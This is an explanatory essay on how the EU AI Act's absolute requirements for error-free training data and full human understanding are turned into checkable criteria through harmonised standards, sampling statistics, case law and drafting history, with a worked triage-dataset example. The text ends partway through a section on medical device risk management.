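# How unattainable absolute requirements become testable criteria in machine learning standards

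## How laws leave absolute requirements to technical standards

An absolute requirement is a legal demand that allows no shortfall, such as a rule that food contain no filth or that data contain no errors. Nobody can meet such a demand every time, and often nobody could prove that they had. Officials and engineers therefore operationalise the demand by replacing it with criteria someone can check, such as a maximum number of defects in a sample or a record showing that the work followed a set procedure. Food and drug regulators have done this for more than a century. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same problem for machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer.

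The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, included two absolute requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The data used to train, validate and test such a system had to be "free of errors and complete", and the people overseeing the system had to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The Act that Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 requires error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible", and replaces "fully understand" with "properly understand". It does not specify how many errors are too many or how to test whether overseers understand the system well enough.

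No company could meet either demand if it were taken literally. A training set may hold millions of items, many of them labelled by people working quickly, and labels can be checked only by other people, who can also be wrong. Competent people will keep disagreeing about some items, and more checking cannot show which answer is wrong. Understanding is limited too, because engineers know a trained model's behaviour mainly from the inputs they have tried, and the possible inputs vastly outnumber those. Testing therefore cannot rule out unknown abilities or failures. A company could spend without limit and still be unable to prove compliance, while an inspector who read the words strictly could find almost any system in breach.

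### From essential requirement to presumption of conformity

Under the "New Approach" to product law, which the Council adopted in 1985, EU legislation states the result that a product must achieve, called the essential requirement. It leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, where experts from industry and elsewhere agree on specifications. In the AI Act, the essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 10 on data and Article 14 on human oversight.

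The procedure begins with a standardisation request from the Commission. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, from risk management and datasets to cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The Commission asks for specifications that may concern the technology, the process or the method of work and, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" to assess compliance with them. Each standard must include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. The Commission explained accuracy in some detail, defining it as the system's capability to perform its task and warning against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. It wrote just two sentences on data, which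 essentially say that the standard must cover everything in Article 10, and a similarly short passage on human oversight. It did not specify what would satisfy either of these difficult requirements, so that was left to the drafters.

The request went to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021 and drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the AI standards, Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not write the text. The drafters may build on international standards only where these fit the Act. For example, the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, do not match the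 quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard on that subject.

A finished draft, marked "prEN", goes out for public enquiry. National standards bodies collect the comments, and any stakeholder in a member country may submit them, even without belonging to the national body (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). Countries had twelve weeks to comment and vote on the quality management draft (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). Normally the committee then works through the comments, and the national bodies vote formally on the final text. If they approve it, the draft becomes a European standard (EN), which every member body must adopt unchanged as a national standard.

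At this point the document still has no special legal force, because the Commission must first check it against the Act. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has pointed to the Commission's duty to verify, before citing a standard, that it "satisfies the requirements which it aims to cover". If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity.

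The shift is large for an absolute requirement, or one softened by a phrase such as "to the best extent possible". Suppose that JTC 21 writes a dataset standard with a procedure for sampling and correcting labels, and the Commission cites it. A provider (the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells or deploys it under its own name) could then follow the procedure and would no longer have to argue that its data are as free of errors as possible. An authority that disagreed would have to make the case that they are not. In practice, the procedure would become the meaning of the legal phrase, although a court or an authority could still find that a particular system does not comply with the Act.

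### Working without a harmonised standard

Harmonised standards, which are written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, are voluntary. A provider that doesn't follow them is not presumed to comply, and must describe in its technical documentation the solutions it chose instead and show how they meet the requirements. Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or their official substitute in full. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. For the other sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow the standards.

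The official substitute for a harmonised standard is the common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41 of the Act allows this only as a fallback. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that did not comply with the request or did not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission repeals them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

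The standards bodies have missed their deadlines for the AI Act, so one of the four failures has already occurred. The last condition, that no standard is on its way, is harder to show because drafts exist and have forecast publication dates. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the general rules through a new Standardisation Regulation, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let interim documents support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. The Commission estimates that the whole package would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and Council have yet to examine it.

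In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for food and drugs much of what JTC 21 does for AI in Europe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats a food as adulterated if it contains any amount of a filthy substance. An FDA regulation under the Act requires manufacturers to keep natural or unavoidable defects to the lowest level currently feasible. At the next level down, a handbook lists the defect levels at which the FDA will consider taking action. FDA inspectors visit plants and take samples. The rules for drugs follow the same order. The statute requires current good manufacturing practice, regulations spell out what that involves, guidance documents cover particular procedures, and inspectors examine premises and records. A firm may depart from FDA guidance if its own approach satisfies the statute and the regulations, much as an AI provider may depart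 from a harmonised standard. Unlike a harmonised standard, however, FDA guidance gives firms that follow it no presumption of compliance, because it binds neither them nor the agency.

### The AI Act standards in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the European standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. Its renewed request in June 2025 gave the two bodies about ten weeks, until the end of August.

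The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the Official Journal published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Its opening recitals list the late standards among the reasons for a heavier compliance burden than expected.

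By then the standards bodies had changed their procedure to save time. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted exceptional measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The boards called the measures temporary and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. As a result, a loose criterion that somebody spots during the enquiry may not be tightened until the second edition, and providers would work from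 the first in the meantime.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems for providers, has gone from public enquiry to legal effect. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work. Following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the requirements on data quality or on what the people overseeing its system understand.

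The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels itself, so it leaves part of the problem to them. JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. Lithuania took comments until mid-July, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), took them until 11 November. *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry by the standards distributor iTeh, lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date.

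The draft that bears directly on error-free data is prEN 18284, on dataset quality and governance, and the draft that bears directly on understanding is prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed both as under development in July 2026. In late October the European Parliament's researchers still described every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as unfinished.

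The human oversight draft appears under different part numbers in different sources because JTC 21 has split and renumbered the parts of prEN 18229. In an older data sheet from Portail Qualité, part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. In the July 2026 list, part 1 covers only logging, part 2 covers transparency and part 3 covers human oversight. The May 2026 text of prEN 18228 still refers to part 1 by its old title.

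The postponed dates leave some time for the standards to take effect, though less than it seems. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would have legal effect around the start of July 2027 if it is published at the end of March, five months before the first high-risk duties apply. The logging standard would follow about two months later, since iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* forecasts its publication for 30 May 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before both forecast dates, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

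Outsiders have had trouble following the work. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft, although the EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. The October 2026 proposal would create free repositories for them. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on 27 November for more openness about how the AI standards are developed.

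By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

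## What makes a requirement impossible to meet or to check

People call a legal requirement impossible for at least four reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, accepting a small number of mistakes helps when a dataset is too large to clean completely, but not when a label has no right answer.

### Four kinds of impossibility

Sometimes a requirement can't be checked because nothing determines what would meet it. Suppose a company building a filter for abusive comments asks five annotators, the people who label data, whether "Nice work, genius" is an insult. Three say yes and two call it friendly teasing. Asking a hundred more would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it wouldn't show who is right, because there may be no further fact to discover. Annotators often disagree in this way. A demand for the "correct" label only makes sense once someone adopts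 a rule for deciding which labels are wrong, such as taking the majority view of five trained annotators.

A better definition can also make a requirement attainable when it had seemed impossible. The US Clean Water Act aims to restore the "integrity" of the nation's waters, a goal many people came to regard as out of reach. In *The Decline and (Possible) Renewal of Aspiration in the Clean Water Act*, Adler (2013) argued that regulators could make much more progress by defining integrity more precisely, for instance through biological criteria for water quality or a description of the condition they want for a particular watershed. He thought this might also weaken the belief that the goal is infeasible.

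In a database of a billion dates of birth, "correct" needs no further definition, but nobody could get every entry right. Suppose clerks mistype one entry in 10,000, which makes 100,000 mistakes, and a complete recheck catches 99% of them, leaving 1,000. A second recheck would leave about ten and a third would probably leave none, if each one missed mistakes at random. But checkers tend to miss the same difficult entries, such as those copied from a faulty certificate, and some corrections introduce new mistakes. If mistakes occurred independently, even a 50% chance of a perfect database would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 billion. So lawmakers who want a rule that companies can meet have to allow some mistakes.

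A company may also meet a demand without being able to show that it has. An image classifier might recognise every pedestrian it encounters, but testers can try only some of the possible images. A computer can test all of the roughly 4.3 billion settings of a circuit with 32 on/off switches, but the number of possible black-and-white pictures of just 100 by 100 dots has more than 3,000 digits. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover all inputs at once, but only for a property that can be defined exactly, and nobody has exactly defined how a pedestrian looks in a photograph.

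A tester can list what a chess program should do, but the list of things to test in a general-purpose model has no end. A large language model may be able to draft a contract, imitate a relative's writing style or explain a step in a chemical synthesis, and it may do so only in one language, with a web browser or after a particular hint. Someone who has tried 10,000 tasks can't say what share of the model's capabilities that covers, because there is no total to compare it with. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability either, since a better prompt may bring it out. Capability testing therefore tends to start from a short list of named abilities.

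Legal phrases often combine several of these problems. For the comment filter, "free of errors" has no clear meaning where annotators disagree. Even for the clear-cut comments, the company could not remove every mistake from a large collection or prove from a sample that it had. A standards committee has to address these problems in order, because nobody can count errors until the committee has defined what an error is, and choosing a sample size requires knowing how many errors are acceptable.

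### How much a clean sample can prove

Suppose an auditor draws n records at random from a dataset, checks them all and finds no error. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. Each record is correct with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all turn out correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

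Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound, because any higher error rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty.

Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not happened yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the formula gives an upper limit of 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%, and the difference shrinks as the number of patients grows. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3% at this level of confidence.

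For 300 clean records, the bound is 1% (0.994% without the approximation), so a dataset of a million records could contain up to about 10,000 errors. For 3,000 clean records, the bound is 0.1%, or up to about 1,000 errors. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many draws, and no number of draws brings it to zero.

Checking a large part of a dataset does little to verify that it contains zero errors. If a billion records contain exactly one error, an auditor who checks a random half of them has a 50% chance of missing it. To cut that chance to 5%, the auditor has to check 950 million.

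The formula also depends on conditions that AI data often do not meet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, specifies independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Frames from the same video are not independent, because a labeller who misreads one will probably misread the next. If an auditor takes 3,000 frames from 30 videos, the sample may provide little more information than 30 independent draws, and the bound could be nearer 10% than 0.1%. The label on a disputed insult does not fit the two-outcome condition because it is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The probability of an error may also change over time, so a test on last year's inputs cannot establish a bound for next year's.

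The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 records can't rule out an error rate of 2%.

To give a probability that the true error rate lies below the bound, the auditor has to state which error rates seemed plausible before the check, which statisticians call a prior. The 95% is not such a probability, because it is calculated without a prior. Even priors meant to be neutral give different answers. One standard choice leads to a bound of about 3/n and another to about 1.9/n, or 1% and 0.64% for 300 clean records. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real prior information instead, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". If a supplier's last twenty datasets all had error rates near 0.1%, for example,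 a bound of 1% is far too high for the next one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. A regulator who adds up the bounds for ten separate data sources is in effect assuming that all ten are close to their worst plausible value at once.

Even with these refinements, a single wrong record disproves "free of errors", but no sample of correct records can prove it. It therefore matters a great deal how the law treats duties that people cannot fulfil or cannot be sure of fulfilling.

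### How law treats impossible duties

Roman lawyers had a maxim that there is no obligation to do the impossible, *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, and English lawyers have a similar one. Such maxims mainly help people whom some event has prevented from complying. They are less useful against a statute whose requirement was clearly impossible for everyone from the start.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made a more general argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He described several ways a ruler can fail to make law at all, such as keeping the rules secret, applying them to past conduct, making them unintelligible or commanding what people cannot do. Law works by giving people rules to follow, and nobody can follow a rule that requires more than they can do. On this view, a standard fails if it requires the "correct" label for a disputed insult, because that requirement is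 unclear, or a billion perfect records, because that is impossible.

Fuller extended the argument to strict liability, under which people answer for harm even if they took every possible care. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, considered this a mistake, because avoiding liability is possible. A person who is liable for an explosion could have bought less dynamite, but had no way to be sure of avoiding liability. Gardner still saw this as a defect, because people should be able to avoid breaking the law by trying to follow it. Similarly, a provider with 500 labels may well have no errors, but it can't be certain. Gardner thought the defect was more serious in criminal law than in private lawsuits, where sparing the defendant leaves the loss with the victim. Fines under the AI Act are closer to the criminal case, because they go to public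 authorities and not to anyone the system has harmed.

In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with a duty that seemed impossible to meet. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence "every dangerous part of any machinery" securely, unless its position or construction already made it as safe as a fence would. A rotating grindstone injured Frost, who worked for the company. He lost at first but won in the Court of Appeal (1954), and the company appealed to the Lords. Nobody can hold metal against a grindstone behind a complete fence, so complying would make the machine useless.

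The Lords held that the duty still applied. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost*, a summary for law students, they treated it as absolute and found no negligence on Frost's part. Reasonableness did matter in deciding whether a part was dangerous. The case digest *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost* explains that a part counted as dangerous only if danger "may reasonably be anticipated" in the ordinary course of human affairs. Once a part met that test, the employer could not plead that fencing it was impractical.

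The company could technically have complied by shutting the grindstone down. The duty worked as a ban on machines that nobody could fence, and "free of errors" would work in much the same way for AI, since a provider can always comply by not selling its system. This is one reason the maxim about impossible obligations offers less protection than it seems to. Britain kept using grinding wheels, and the Abrasive Wheels Regulations 1970 later set out what guards they needed, so factories had requirements they could check.

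A few words in the statute can produce the opposite result. *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, a 1938 House of Lords case, concerned a mine where dangerous machinery was exposed for a few minutes because there was no other way to repair it. The duty was subject to what was "reasonably practicable". *Health and Safety* (2018), a list of British cases, quotes Lord Atkin's view that the company could not reasonably have avoided the breach.

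In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice considered whether a country may add such words to a duty that EU law states without them. A 1989 directive obliges employers to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes a similar duty, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission objected that this let employers cite the cost of precautions as a defence, although the directive's preamble warns against subordinating safety to purely economic considerations. The United Kingdom replied that the defence was narrow. An employer had to show that the money, time or trouble needed to prevent a risk was grossly disproportionate to it, and courts did not consider what the particular employer could afford.

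The Commission called the employer's duty absolute, yet it accepted that no employer has to provide a workplace with zero risk, and even that an employer might do nothing about a very small risk. But it wanted the employer to remain responsible if an accident then happened. The European Court of Justice treated this as a claim for no-fault liability and found nothing in the directive that required it. The court also held that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty included, so it had not shown that the British wording excluded any part of it.

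The case also showed a difference between legal traditions. During the negotiations, Britain and Ireland had asked for the words "reasonably practicable" in the directive, but the other side had refused. According to the judgment, they asked because common-law courts have to interpret written law literally, so an absolute duty would have caused problems there. The same unqualified phrase can therefore be workable in one country and close to a ban in another, which is a risk for any EU law that courts in 27 member states have to apply.

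The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, welcomed the result in a press release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), which presented the Court as having upheld the phrase. This overstated the judgment, which dismissed the action because the Commission had failed to prove its case. McDonald's *Being reasonable* warned at the time that the matter might not be over. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, had also supported dismissal, but he doubted that employers should have a defence based on anything beyond technical feasibility.

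### Whether absolute wording is worth keeping

The main argument for absolute wording is that it leaves the person who has the duty to offer any excuse for not meeting it. Fuller objected to impossible commands, but he thought that rights and duties matter because they resist qualification. He compared them with contracts, which bind whoever makes them unless there is a specific excuse, such as duress. Frost likewise didn't have to show what kind of guard would have been practical. If a rule required data to be free of errors, an authority could point to an error and leave the provider to account for it.

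Absolute wording also doesn't become outdated. A 1% limit on errors may be demanding when lawmakers adopt it but lax ten years later, when better tools could find most of the remaining errors. But technical progress can also make an absolute rule much stricter than lawmakers expected. This happened with the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US ban on cancer-causing food additives, when laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces. Legal Planet's *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?* (2019), a post on an environmental law blog, also acknowledges a political argument for unworkable laws, which is that public support may fade, and a demanding law passed while support is strong may keep up the pressure afterwards.

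However, a rule that everybody breaks leaves officials to decide whom to punish. Fuller gave the example of a lawmaker who can't find words to separate harmful gambling from a small friendly bet, and is tempted to ban both and let prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. He thought such "selective enforcement" was already too common. Strictly enforcing an impossible rule is unjust, but overlooking breaches weakens respect for the law. An authority enforcing a requirement for error-free data would face the same choice with almost every provider it inspected.

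Officials who overlook breaches usually end up setting their own threshold. In *Attempting the Impossible*, Allott described how the British police, when most drivers were ignoring the 70 mph limit, announced that they would not prosecute anyone driving below 85. When Allott drove at 70 in the slow lane, ten cars passed him for every one he passed. The police, rather than Parliament, had therefore set the working limit. Driving at 70 is possible, so the example shows what happens to a widely disobeyed rule, whatever the reason people disobey it. Not all strict rules are widely disobeyed. More than 90% of drivers wore seat belts once the law required it, although the police rarely prosecuted those who didn't.

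Legal Planet suggests that courts and administrators who get used to treating impossible deadlines as guidelines may start to treat other legal duties the same way, which would create uncertainty for companies and weaken requirements they could have met. Critics of the US Clean Air Act have made similar complaints for decades. Giovinazzo recounts in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that they regard the Act's goals as symbolic because Congress was never sure how to reach them or whether anyone could.

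The evidence on whether impossible goals work is thin. Past experience with impossible deadlines was not a controlled experiment, as a Legal Planet post points out. California, by contrast, cut its carbon emissions through a series of ambitious but attainable targets, which it had met on schedule as of 2019. According to the post, this approach probably would not have worked as well for federal pollution law, because agreement on tightening the standards had broken down by the early 1980s. The post argues tentatively against knowingly passing unworkable laws, but says the question probably can't be settled.

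Lawmakers can keep much of the appeal of absolute wording without using it. British employers have to do only what is reasonably practicable, but they must prove that doing more was not, and more becomes practicable as technology improves. Such a qualifier gives up the outcome in Frost's case, where an employer that could not make the machine safe could not lawfully use it. Absolute wording is easiest to defend where lawmakers would accept that outcome.

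## "To the best extent possible": duties limited by a qualifier

Legislators added a qualifier, a phrase that limits a duty, to both of the AI Act's absolute requirements. Providers can now comply, but they have to work out how much checking or understanding is enough. Part of the answer is in the drafting history, because the legislators considered several other wordings and did not adopt them.

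### How the two phrases changed

The Commission published its proposal, which required data to be "free of errors and complete", in April 2021, and member states began commenting that autumn. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a first compromise text from November, records that 18 member states had sent written comments on the first 29 articles. The Slovenian Presidency, which was chairing the talks, had time to redraft only the first seven, so redrafting of the article on data was left until 2022.

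In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), Eva Maydell, the member who drafted it, objected that a dataset that was 100% accurate and free of errors was not feasible, that the requirement might give users a false sense of a system's reliability, and that data with gaps could still be valuable. Under her amendment, providers would have used their "best-efforts" to ensure that data were "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards".

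The Council, which represents the national governments, kept the Commission's words in its December 2022 position but put "to the best extent possible" in front of them. Hoffmeister (2023), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the original demand "almost impossible" to comply with and thought the Council had noticed the same problem.

In its June 2023 amendments, Parliament dropped Maydell's references to best efforts and industry standards. It instead required datasets, "including the labels", to be "appropriately vetted for errors" and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose". It also wanted all the data quality criteria to apply only as far as was technically feasible in the relevant market segment.

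"Vetted" would have been much easier to check than "free of errors", because an inspector could ask for the vetting records. But it describes what the provider does, not what the data are like. A provider could have found thousands of wrong labels while vetting a dataset, left them in place and argued that it had complied.

The final text of Article 10(3) combines the two positions. Datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and complete, though only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". The main qualifier came from the Council, while "sufficiently" and "in view of the intended purpose" came from Parliament. The negotiators rejected "vetted" and the condition about market segments, so the law again describes the data. They moved the mention of labels to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede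 the articles and help courts interpret them.

The wording on human oversight changed in a similar way. The Commission wanted the people overseeing a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, so that they could detect and address anomalies as soon as possible. Maydell proposed "sufficiently understand" instead. She agreed that they had to understand the system well enough to notice when something was wrong, but wrote that understanding every detail of a complex machine learning process was not necessarily needed and would not always be possible for companies with few employees and limited resources.

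Parliament adopted that phrase and limited it to the "relevant" capacities and limitations. According to Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Parliament thereby recognised that complete understanding of a partly autonomous system is hardly feasible, if at all. They consider the final wording of Article 14(4)(a), "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", an appropriate compromise.

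The word "relevant" probably matters more than the change of adverb. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do, but a provider can list the abilities and weaknesses that matter when a hospital uses its system to sort patients. "Properly" concerns how well the overseers must understand them, which a later section covers. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Griesel and Matschak think this leaves little room for weak oversight, because every system that Article 14 covers is high-risk.

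The 2026 amendments changed neither phrase, as shown by the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amended articles on the European Commission's website, *Article 10* and *Article 14*. However, the Commission's plain-language summary of Article 10, which is not legally binding, still describes the datasets as "free of errors" without any qualifier.

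The amendments removed a similar qualifier from Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use their systems) previously had to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. The legislators made this a duty to make an effort but left the "best extent" duty on data unchanged.

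### What "possible" could mean for a triage dataset

Suppose a company develops software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. It trains the software on the records of 100,000 past visits, in which nurses have labelled each patient as urgent or able to wait. By the judgement of senior doctors, 2,000 of the labels (2%) are wrong, and 300 of these are dangerous because they mark an urgent patient as able to wait. Having senior doctors review every record, at six minutes each, would take 10,000 hours and cost €1 million at €100 an hour. The review would correct three-quarters of the errors, leaving 500 wrong labels (0.5%).

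Whether the company has to pay for the review depends partly on whether it owes an effort or a result. Lawyers in France and several other countries distinguish the two. A doctor usually owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure, while a haulier has to deliver the goods. If Article 10(3) creates a duty of effort, the company complies as long as it chose competent nurses, gave them clear instructions and checked their work sensibly, even though 2% of the labels are wrong. If it creates a duty of result, the company does not comply, however careful it was, because the data could have an error rate of 0.5% and so at 2% are not free of errors to the best extent possible.

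The wording favours a duty of result. The sentence describes the datasets, not the provider's conduct, and the legislators did not adopt the wordings about conduct available to them, "best-efforts" and "vetted". The rewritten Article 4 shows how they word a duty of effort. In practice, duties of result and effort overlap, because an authority can hardly judge what was possible without asking what the provider tried. They differ most when the provider could not have noticed a problem. For example, if a labelling contractor secretly did careless work, the provider may have made every reasonable effort even though better labels were possible.

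It also matters for whom the result has to be possible. A company with ten employees may be unable to raise €1 million for the review, while a large one could easily pay. If "possible" means possible for the individual provider, the small company complies with 2% of its labels wrong and the large one does not, although patients face the same risk from both. The alternative is to compare both with the state of the art, meaning what competent developers of triage software can currently achieve. That would usually be stricter for the small company but could be more lenient for the large one, which would not need a second review if nobody in the field considered it good practice.

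Several details of the Act suggest that "the best extent possible" should be measured against the state of the art. Article 10(3) uses that phrase, whereas the old Article 4 referred to what providers and deployers could do to "their" best extent. Article 8 requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 17 allows smaller companies to run simpler quality management systems, but they must still respect "the level of protection required". These are only hints, since different negotiators worked on different articles and may not have compared their wording. The state of the art is also a low standard in a field where everyone is careless.

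The Act does not say whether a provider may take cost into account. In the example, the full review costs about €670 for each label it corrects. Most of those errors are fairly harmless, so it may make more sense to count only the dangerous ones. If the review corrects three-quarters of these too, it corrects 225, at about €4,400 each. If the company could skip the review only by showing that the expense was grossly disproportionate to the risk, as a British employer must, it would probably fail, because a system that learns from such labels may leave urgent patients waiting. If cost is irrelevant, the company has to keep paying for reviews until further checking no longer improves the labels. For a large dataset, that is close to the absolute requirement that the qualifier was supposed to soften.

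The text supports arguments both for and against counting cost as a limit on what is "possible". Article 14 contains the word "proportionate" and Article 10(3) does not, which suggests that cost doesn't count. However, Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase Parliament proposed in place of the Commission's "as far as possible". If the legislators saw a difference between the two phrases, "possible" in Article 10 may cover more than technical limits, including what a provider can afford. EU courts also interpret legislation in the light of a general principle of proportionality, so they would probably hesitate to demand unlimited spending for a trivial gain.

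The last ambiguity is whether the duty concerns each record or the dataset as a whole. If it concerns each record, the company must answer for 2,000 separate errors, including the harmless ones. It would have no excuse for an error it had found and left in place, because correcting a known mistake is possible. If the duty concerns the whole dataset, an authority would ask whether the data, with their remaining errors, are as suitable for triage as they could be.

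Judging the dataset as a whole would give credit to a company that concentrated on the dangerous errors. Suppose the senior doctors recheck only the 8,000 patients whom the nurses marked as able to wait but whom the hospital admitted within a day, which takes 800 hours and costs €80,000. If they correct 240 of the 300 dangerous labels, the number of dangerous errors falls by 80%, but the overall error rate falls only from 2% to 1.76%. An authority that counted every wrong record equally would see only the small fall in the overall rate.

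The words "in view of the intended purpose" support judging the dataset as a whole, although in Parliament's version they came straight after "as complete as possible" and may qualify only completeness. The last sentence of Article 10(3) gives stronger support because it allows datasets to have the required characteristics individually or in combination, which makes little sense if every record has to be correct. But it may also create a loophole. The company could add 300,000 clean records from other hospitals and reduce its error rate to 0.5% without correcting any labels. An authority would have to object that all the dangerous errors were still in the dataset.

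The wording and the drafting history support reading this as a duty of result that depends on the state of the art and on whether the whole dataset suits its purpose. On that reading, the company should at least pay for the €80,000 recheck, which removes most of the dangerous errors fairly cheaply. Whether it must also do the full review depends mainly on cost, on which the text gives the least guidance. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon, because the duty does not apply to triage systems until December 2027.

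### "As far as possible" in medical device law

European law on medical devices has used almost the same qualifier since the 1990s, and the dispute there was also about cost. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" through safe design. For risks they could not eliminate, they had to add protective measures where appropriate, such as alarms, and then inform users about the remaining risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used nearly the same sequence in its article on risk management.

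Manufacturers usually met this duty by following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Under the standard, a manufacturer lists the ways a device could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares these estimates with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then reduces the risks that fail the criteria and assesses the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

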